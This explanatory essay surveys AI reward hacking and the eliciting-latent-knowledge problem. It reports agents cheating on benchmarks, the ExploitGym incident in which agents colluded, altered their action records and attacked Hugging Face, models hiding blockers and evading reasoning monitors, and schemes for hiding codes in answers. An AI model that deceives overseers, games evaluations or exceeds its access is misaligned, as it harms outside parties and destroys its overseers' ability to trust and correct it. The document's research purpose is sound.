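METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used trial submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

| How METR counts an attempt to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
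|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Someone who saw only the raw score would think the model's time horizon was at least 24 times as long as the usual rule gives. The benchmark score here corresponds to the camera picture, and it could have misled the people who had to decide whether the model was dangerous.

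*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for AI Safety, looks beyond programming and tests nine AI agents in ten kinds of work. Each task makes it clear that the user expects honest work, but also contains a clue to an easier way. One task asks an agent to work out where a photograph was taken, and the picture's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the clue counts as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

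Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The rates also varied widely by kind of work. Astra never looked for the existing solution when it repaired software, but it cheated in 90% of the mathematical research tasks. Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in five of the ten categories, and its 62% rate in mathematics accounts for more than half of its overall rate.

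Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, once had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's work and reasoned that it shouldn't look because using it would misrepresent its abilities, but opened the file in its next action. An AI's ability to state the right rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow it, as Yudkowsky said in reply to Barnett.

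Some faked work resembles the SmartVault example even more closely. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, recalls in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that his team first noticed shortcuts in an earlier study of freelance jobs. For example, an agent might use an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model it hadn't built.

A critic could object that the CheatBench agents often broke no explicit rule, and that reading a colleague's file is normal in many offices. Phan and colleagues answer that an interviewer can expect a candidate's own work without listing every forbidden act, and that a list of prohibitions would also tell the agent what someone was checking for. When they added a reminder such as "Don't cheat!", many agents cheated much less, though not all stopped. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work.

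Changing a single sentence had an even larger effect in a chess task. An earlier version asked agents to beat the best chess programs in the world. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Agents that wanted to win at any cost should have cheated under both descriptions. The result suggests that some of what looks like a goal is a guess about what the task allows, so a high rate of cheating on such a test doesn't prove that a model has lasting bad values.

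More capable models may be more inclined to cheat. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer models, even when they found an opportunity to.

The rates also depend on what researchers count. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of hacking tests, describes an earlier audit in which Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%. That audit counted solutions that agents had looked up online or obtained by overwriting the tests. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts and probing of the test's infrastructure. An audit of successful attempts misses agents that try to find the answers and fail, even though they have shown the same inclination as those that succeed.

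### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. During the test, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

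According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had a universal cheat that would let them pass within four hours. But they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to make their success appear legitimate, including ways to alter the records of their actions. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

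As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat, and it existed only in their reasoning. This fits the experiments with o3, in which a model's behaviour followed its beliefs about what graders reward. It also means that an AI may do damage to satisfy a grader it has imagined, even when the real grader would have accepted something simpler.

This incident strongly supports Jenner and Treutlein's argument, because the agents searched for errors in the scoring and harmed an outside company while doing so. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway. But some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. METR's findings therefore show what the agents worked towards during those days, but not which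 goal, if any, they would carry into a different setting.

The test was also unusual. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some built on an internal model it describes as highly persistent, and Phan and colleagues note that the agents ran with reduced safeguards. Users of a released product would rarely create such conditions. But the great majority of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

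METR's account has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important was removed without a note in the text. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. An investigation that depends on such records can miss falsified passages that are hard to detect.

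The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had also documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or made up results. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such conduct, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports about its own models. These incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one test, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

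### A model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. As Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

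Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had meanwhile improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described the balance as difficult. A reward for finishing tasks encourages an agent to get round obstacles, some of which people put there on purpose. For example, an agent that can't open a folder may have met a software fault or a deliberate restriction, and the finished work may look the same either way.

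The decision is good evidence that a developer can detect some misconduct before release and act on it to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI made the measurements, and outsiders can't tell from press reports how often the model misbehaved. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to look for the root cause, keep the same underlying model and train it with rewards for correct behaviour. That will work to the extent that the new training rewards honest reports and not ones that merely sound honest.

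A successor followed within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reported that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, has a page on "blocker deception", the company's term for when the model conceals something that prevented it from finishing its work.

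The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new model and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An accountant who prepares a company's figures correctly but doesn't mention missing invoices has a similar fault, because someone reading the figures has no reason to ask about the invoices.

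### How rare is the misconduct?

Developers have published figures that make their models look much safer than the incidents do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks like those its staff give to Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned and credits changes throughout its training, from the choice of data to the grading.

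*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, questions this conclusion. The two models came out less than two months apart, so their training was probably similar. In that short time, OpenAI would have had to correct a serious tendency to cheat, using new techniques. This is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't identify an error in the measurement.

CheatBench may explain why OpenAI's figures look better than others. Codex tasks are mostly software work, where Phan and colleagues also found no cheating by Astra. The high rates came from tasks involving mathematics, photographs, arithmetic and biology. OpenAI may therefore have fixed the problem in the work it examined most closely, but not in work it examined less.

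An outside test in December 2026 found some very low rates of cheating. The security company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example of what the test counted as cheating. An agent that had to free space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

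GPT-6.2 Astra did something of this kind in only 0.8% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 followed with 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Three of the models Gray Swan tested also appear in CheatBench.

| Model | Cheating rate in CheatBench, September 2026 | Reward hacking in Gray Swan's test, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
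| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

A different model did worst in each test, but Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two in both. This counts against the idea that training with rewards must produce an AI that cheats whenever it can. Some developers have evidently found ways to make cheating much rarer, at least in situations like these. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls their conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

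Anthropic also publishes overall risk judgements. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, as "very low" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In September the company rated the misalignment risk of Opus 5.5 as "low". These ratings summarise the chance of serious harm, so Opus 5 could cheat on a protein task without contradicting them.

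The value of such a rating depends on the tests behind it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, another LessWrong post, examines an earlier rating of "very low" and argues that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence in places. The rating relied on behavioural tests that may not measure what they are supposed to. The model may also have recognised the tests, and similar AI systems served as judges. The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

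### Fewer faults or better-hidden ones

If a monitor flags half as many faults in a new model, the developer can't tell from that number alone whether the model commits fewer faults or conceals them better. Suppose one model commits 1,000 serious faults and the monitor catches 60% of them, which gives 600 flags. The next model gets 300 flags. It may have committed 500 faults, with the monitor still catching 60%, or 1,000 again, with the monitor catching only 30%.

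In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because a developer who notices cheating would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. One incident that OpenAI shared with METR involved an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct.

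This reasoning is sound as long as nobody has an independent check on the monitor, though it can seem unfair to developers because it treats both good and bad results as grounds for concern. Mowshowitz quotes two findings from the GPT-6.2 card that make such a check more important. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.

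Recognising a test apparently didn't change how agents behaved in CheatBench, where those that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty cheated as often as the others. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later, may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the start of one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

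One explanation is that Fable 5.2 behaves well when it thinks people are watching. A more innocent one is that the sentence made the purpose of the task clearer, as a reminder not to cheat would. The experiment covered a single task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Fable 5.2 had also seemed almost perfectly honest on a wider set of tasks, with a cheating rate near zero in most of them. But in some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions by enough to matter. Although peralice was specifically looking for cheating, the model's report at first made the grader appear to be wrong.

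OpenAI has found a case in which recognising tests made models look worse than they were. *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how someone might be testing them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. This is one company's study of one kind of behaviour, but it suggests that such tests can still help a developer choose the safer of two models.

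Choosing the safer model doesn't show that it is safe enough. In the vault, ten plans in a million, or one in 100,000, were perfect fakes. If an agent did something disastrous at that rate, a simulation of 54,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of containing no disasters. A million tasks would almost certainly include several, but the monitor would count them as successes if they looked like good work.

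## Can the feedback be made to tell a safe diamond from a faked picture?

A monitor that counts faked pictures as good work gives an AI no reason to stop faking them. The SmartVault's owner needs feedback that depends on the diamond itself. Christiano and colleagues hope to get it from the predictor's *latent knowledge*, information it has worked out but doesn't show in its ordinary output, such as the fact that the camera is playing a recording.

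One part of the predictor works out what is going on, and another turns the result into a forecast picture. The developers would add a *reporter*, a part that uses the same result to answer questions in words. Before marking a plan, people would ask the reporter whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. If the answer was no, they would give the plan a bad mark, even if the picture looked perfect and they did not know how the trick worked. If the reporter always answered truthfully, faking the picture would not improve a plan's mark.

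Developers can't train the reporter on the hardest questions, because people don't know the answers, but they could train it on easy ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest first letting a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. They hope that a reporter that answers honestly about the weak AI will also answer honestly about a strong one. They find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the room, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that understanding into words.

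### Two reporters with the same marks

The reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". A direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching description.

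But the reporter could also become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person who saw the plan and the forecast picture would believe, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each kind of reporter would answer when asked whether the diamond was still in the vault.

| What happens | What people conclude from the picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door shuts and the thief leaves | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
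| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| The thief plays a perfect recording | The diamond is safe | No | Yes |

Training includes only cases like the first two, where people are sure of the answer and right. Both reporters get full marks on these cases, so the developers can't tell from the marks which one they have.

If people make mistakes in training, the human simulator does better than the direct translator. Suppose people answer 100 of 10,000 training questions wrongly, in ways that are predictable from the picture. A human simulator can match all 10,000 of their answers, while a direct translator that answers every question correctly matches only 9,900.

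Even with perfect training answers, a human simulator might be easier to learn. A predictor that models the world as atoms would need a complicated translation to answer questions about diamonds. If simulating a person takes less computation than that translation, training could produce the simulator instead.

### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game on paper. A *builder* proposes a training method. A *breaker* then describes a possible world in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or propose a better method.

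The breaker's story may be unlikely, but it has to describe a clear failure. The AI must understand the question and have the information to answer it correctly, yet give a plainly wrong answer. A dispute about whether a chipped diamond is still the same diamond wouldn't count.

This standard is much stricter than the one engineers usually apply. A lock that a burglar could open only by using an undiscovered law of physics is still a good lock. Christiano and colleagues accept the strictness because they fear that a method that works for AI systems about as capable as people could fail on more capable systems soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. But a method that fails this standard might still work well on the AI systems people build.

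In one round, the builder suggests that a human operator run the vault and try to fool human observers. The operator knows what happened, so they can label tricks that the observers would miss. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observers will miss the trick, answer wrongly and be penalized.

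The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks for all 100 flaws. That reporter passes every test the operator can set, but it would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

The builder might then give people AI assistants. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, which may help the judge notice flaws that would be hard to find alone. Other schemes break a hard question into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they can, but they still see a problem. Explaining something may take far more computation than predicting it. Training an AI to predict how a protein folds, for instance, might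 take much less computation than training one that can tell people why it folds that way. Assistants with limited computation might therefore never teach people everything the predictor has learned. This is an objection to relying on debate as a guarantee, but it doesn't show that assistants would miss the fakes an ordinary vault AI might produce, such as a recording or a glass replica.

A related idea is to train the reporter on answers from increasingly careful judges and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge who is better than any used in training but still fallible.

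### Remedies from the prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to act as builders. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples already on the centre's list, but it did not have to solve the problem. The centre then described how each main kind of proposal could fail.

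Several entrants wanted to reward the reporter for varied answers. Suppose 1,000 forecasts show a diamond and 50 of them are perfect fakes. A human simulator answers that the diamond is safe every time, because the fakes look the same as the rest. A direct translator answers that the diamond is gone in 50 cases, so its answers vary more.

But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers. If a person looking at such a picture would put the chance of a fake at 5%, the reporter could answer "gone" in 50 cases chosen using some irrelevant detail of the predictor's internal state. Its answers would then vary as much as honest ones, but on average only 2.5 of the 50 plans it rejected would be fakes.

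Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers should be *continuous*, so that a small change in the world never causes a big change in what it reports. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond on its pedestal. The thief makes ten attempts, each twice as fast as the last, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of video. A direct translator reports a theft every time. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt was almost the same as the ninth.

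It is hard to decide what counts as a small change. Developers might measure changes in the predictor's internal state, but these needn't match changes in the world. If the predictor stores what it knows in something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its state but can mean that the diamond is stolen rather than safe. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly and would incur the penalty. The centre had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favoured honesty.

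The largest group of prizewinners wanted to make the reporter useful to a second AI. For example, the second AI might use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. True answers should help it do this. Answers that the dishonest reporter chose using irrelevant details might contain as much information in principle, but the second AI could have great trouble decoding them.

The reporter could get around this with a code. It might hide information in its choice of words, which developers could prevent by allowing only "yes" and "no". But it could then hide information in its answers to questions that people can't check. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so if the true answers didn't matter, the reporter could send any of 1,024 messages.

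Developers could reject answers that contradict each other and leave out questions about irrelevant places, such as the far side of the moon. This would make a code harder to use, and the centre considers it a substantial extra assumption that one would still work. But when tampering is possible, a picture does not settle many relevant facts, including whether anyone tampered at all. The reporter could also use its answers about those facts as a code.

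Another winning idea resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system which learns honesty early will stay honest as it improves. Developers would start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions about it. They would then strengthen the predictor in small steps, updating the reporter each time, so that adjusting the honest reporter would always be easier than replacing it.

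This could fail if the predictor starts to represent the world in a completely new way. Suppose it used to track objects and now tracks atoms as well. The reporter needs a new translation for the atoms, and simulating a person might be easier than learning one. It could then answer honestly about whatever the predictor still represents as objects, but give people's likely beliefs about everything else.

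The counterexamples show how each remedy might fail, but not how often. They also depend on a human simulator being much simpler or faster than a direct translator, which may not be true of the models people build.

### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show how facts about the world, an AI's decisions and its score affect one another. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather after reading a report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind but not the sunshine. The AI may be able to infer whether the sun was out, because sunshine affects the other measurements. But the developers can't observe the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from it to the AI's score. Similarly, a diagram of the vault has no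 arrow from the diamond to the score.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the most likely one according to the AI's own beliefs. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, truthfulness and honesty coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information, so rewarding true answers looks like a sensible way to train honesty.

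But an *evaluator*, either a person or a machine, has to decide which answers are true. The AI gets 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, a more general version of the human simulator.

They prove that if an AI can learn to predict the mistakes evaluators make during training, then every AI that gets the highest possible score is an evaluation simulator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training questions involve glass replicas, and the evaluator always takes them for diamonds. An honest AI that can recognise glass scores 950, while an evaluation simulator scores 1,000. If the evaluator instead made 50 mistakes at random, an AI couldn't predict them, and honest answers would still earn the highest score it could expect, about 950.

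Real mistakes are probably of both kinds. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing, which suggests that some of the judges' mistakes followed a pattern the model could learn.

The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. It states that training may then produce an evaluation simulator, if training does not favor any one of the AIs that score as highly as possible over the others. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator would give.

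- In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals.
- An AI that only wants to match the evaluator therefore scores as highly as an honest one.
- In some situation outside training the evaluator is wrong, and this AI gives the wrong answer even though it knows better.
- If training is indifferent between AIs with the highest score, it may produce this one.

Suppose both AIs answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, then move to a building where 10 of 100 questions involve a perfect fake. The honest AI gets all 100 right and the evaluation simulator gets 90 right. An evaluator who believed the fakes would give the honest AI 90 points and the evaluation simulator 100.

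The paper's abstract presents this as proof that no training method that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, but it leaves out the condition that training be indifferent. Real training may favour one top-scoring AI over another, for instance because it is simpler, and the continuity penalty was an attempt to make training favour an honest AI in this way. However, Friedl and colleagues count training as indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either AI. The theorem therefore still applies if developers have only a vague hope that honesty is simpler.

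The word "may" also limits what the theorem establishes, and the theorem gives no probabilities. A training method that produced an honest reporter 999 times in 1,000 would fall short of certainty, but many owners would be glad to have it.

Christiano and colleagues made essentially the same argument in 2021, when they pointed out that the two reporters behave identically in training, so it gives little new reason for pessimism. But it does show that a guaranteed solution would need either an evaluator who is never wrong or a way to prefer the honest AI without relying on its score.

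Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer. A predictor that represented only atoms might have no single belief about "the diamond", much as a list of every brick in a city has no entry for "the old town".

### Reading a model's internal activity

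The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using these to provide feedback. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple formula that developers train to detect a fact from the numbers inside a running network. If a probe could detect whether the predictor represents the diamond as safe, the owner wouldn't have to trust the reporter's answers.

A probe can fail in the same way as a reporter, though. A network that forecasts camera pictures must represent what the picture will show. A probe trained on easy cases, where the picture is always right, might learn to detect whether the picture shows the diamond instead of whether the diamond is there.

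*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether simple methods can tell the two apart. It introduces four sets of examples in which several measurements are meant to show whether something is true. One set is based on the SmartVault. Each of its examples is a short Python program with a diamond in a vault and lines of code in which a robber and a protector act. Three measurements then check the vault's greatest hardness, its greatest shine, and whether its description includes the word "Diamond".

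In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass. A rock in the vault is hard enough to satisfy the hardness check, and the protector's code has altered the other two so that they always pass.

Another set consists of stories by GPT-4, each about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. Some of the AIs plan to deceive the auditor instead of earning the money. In a third set, which its creators call very artificial, the task is to judge whether a text has a certain property. In the last set, the task is to judge whether a program is correct, and the measurements are tests. For example, a program that should add two numbers but only doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

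Each set has a *trusted* part, with simple cases where the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part, where some good measurements are fake. The vault programs had 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and a tenth of the untrusted ones were fakes. The detection methods could use all the measurements but not the truth about the untrusted cases.

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of using it to detect tampering. One method uses cases where the measurements disagree. If the shine and hardness are right but the description is wrong, a thief has probably tried to tamper with the measurements and not quite succeeded. They trained a probe to tell these cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also detect fully successful tampering.

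Another probe learned to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes would produce more unusual activity inside the model than real successes. A different method removed the signal for whether all the measurements looked good from the model's internal activity, then trained a probe on what was left. That probe would have to rely on something else, perhaps whether the success was real.

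They scored each detection method by the chance that it rated a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. As a ceiling, they also trained a probe on the true answers, which a real owner wouldn't have. The middle column below gives the same kind of score for how well the model predicted whether all the measurements would look good.

| Set of examples | Predicting the measurements | Detecting the fakes |
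|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about profit | 0.91 | Three kinds of probe beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Properties of a text | 0.75 | The best probe beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Correct programs | 0.80 | No method did better than the simplest baselines |

The vault result is encouraging, but its size is unclear. Roger and colleagues write in one passage that no method came close to the ceiling and in others that four methods nearly matched it.

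The stories directly test the hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will be honest about hard ones. When the researchers trained a probe only on the trusted stories, it scored well below 0.5 on the rest, which is worse than guessing, and tended to rate the fakes above the real successes. The probe that looked for failed tampering did best on the same stories, which gives some reason for hope.

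That probe needs some tampering attempts to fail. Roger and colleagues point out that the text and program datasets contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence, which may be why the methods did badly there. In its post about held-out sensors, the Alignment Research Center had considered a similar hope, that hidden tampering resembles tampering that people can see. It worried that a very capable AI's plan might be so delicate that any small change would prevent the tampering altogether, leaving developers with no failed attempts to learn from.

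Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is an AI searching for fakes that get past the detector. They prepared their fakes in advance. Suppose a detector catches nine of the ten fakes among the vault's million plans. An AI that compares all the plans will choose the tenth, so the diamond is no safer than before.

The same detector is much more useful if the AI searches less. When the AI takes the best of 100 random plans, the detector cuts the chance that it picks a fake from about 0.1% to 0.01%. An imperfect detector therefore works best with a limit on how hard the AI pursues its score, such as quantilization.

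Friedl and colleagues call for more tests on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden knowledge, such as those in *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (2024), by Mallen and colleagues. Researchers know what such a model is concealing, so they can check whether a method finds it. But planted knowledge may be easier to find than knowledge a model picked up by itself, so success on these tests would be weaker evidence that a method would work on a predictor that had learned to forecast a hacked camera.

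They also cite *Activation Oracles* (2025), in which Karvonen and colleagues train language models to explain internal activity. A model that explains a predictor's internal activity is a kind of reporter. Developers would still need to check whether it had learned to describe that activity or only to give explanations that people find convincing.

### Good pictures with unusual causes

The owner might not need to find the predictor's belief about the diamond. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano suggests asking instead whether the forecast picture looks good for the usual reason. Normally a camera keeps showing a diamond because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and made something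 that reflects light the same way.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would look for this difference inside the predictor. Developers would collect cases where the diamond was actually safe and find an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to forecast a diamond. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. Because this method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, as an ordinary anomaly detector does, it might catch a theft even when the inputs look normal.

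The training cases may include a little tampering that nobody noticed. To allow for this, the proposed method uses a small number ε that is larger than the share of cases due to tampering. The plan counts as suspicious if some set of reasons explains at least 1 − ε of the training cases but not the new picture. The table applies a simplified version of this rule to invented figures.

| Why the picture shows a diamond | Share of training cases | Suspicious if ε = 0.12% | Suspicious if ε = 0.07% |
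|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | No |
| A locked door stops the thief | 9.85% | No | No |
| A trapdoor catches the thief | 0.1% | Yes | No |
| Someone fakes the picture | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |

With ε at 0.12%, the method can leave out the trapdoor and still explain 99.9% of the cases, so the trapdoor looks as suspicious as a fake. If ε is lowered to 0.07%, the explanation must include the trapdoor, and the fake is the only suspicious reason left. The owner therefore benefits from knowing that tampering is very rare in the training cases.

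False alarms are a bigger problem when the AI does something new. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, every successful defence is an unusual reason for the diamond to appear on camera, so the detector might flag a good new defence along with the fakes. An owner who rejected every flagged plan would avoid the fakes but also lose the good defence. The penalty on unusual plans discussed earlier had the same drawback.

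Christiano suggests that a second instrument could help. Suppose the pedestal has a pressure plate as well as a camera. Whether the thief stays at home or runs into a new trap, both instruments give good readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who fakes the readings has to tamper with the camera and the plate separately. The detector could therefore look for the latest event that normally explains both readings, and accept a new defence if it works through that event. As of 2022, the centre had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

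The same approach might expose a deceptively aligned AI. Its good answers in training and its deliberate lies afterwards would have different causes inside the network, even if it used the same knowledge for both. Developers could then stop the AI and retrain it on the case that exposed it, if a short shutdown did no serious harm.

To find out whether the approach works, the centre proposed simpler tests. In one, an attacker trains a network to behave normally except when it receives a secret trigger, and a defender has to recognise inputs that contain the trigger. The network's output then has two causes, and researchers can easily check whether the defender has told them apart. Roger and colleagues drew on this work for experiments in which the probes had to separate real diamonds from fakes using differences in the model's internal activity.

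In 2022 the centre was dividing its theoretical work among three problems: defining an explanation precisely, using explanations to detect anomalies, and finding explanations in a large network. Christiano was hopeful about the overall approach but thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible by any method.
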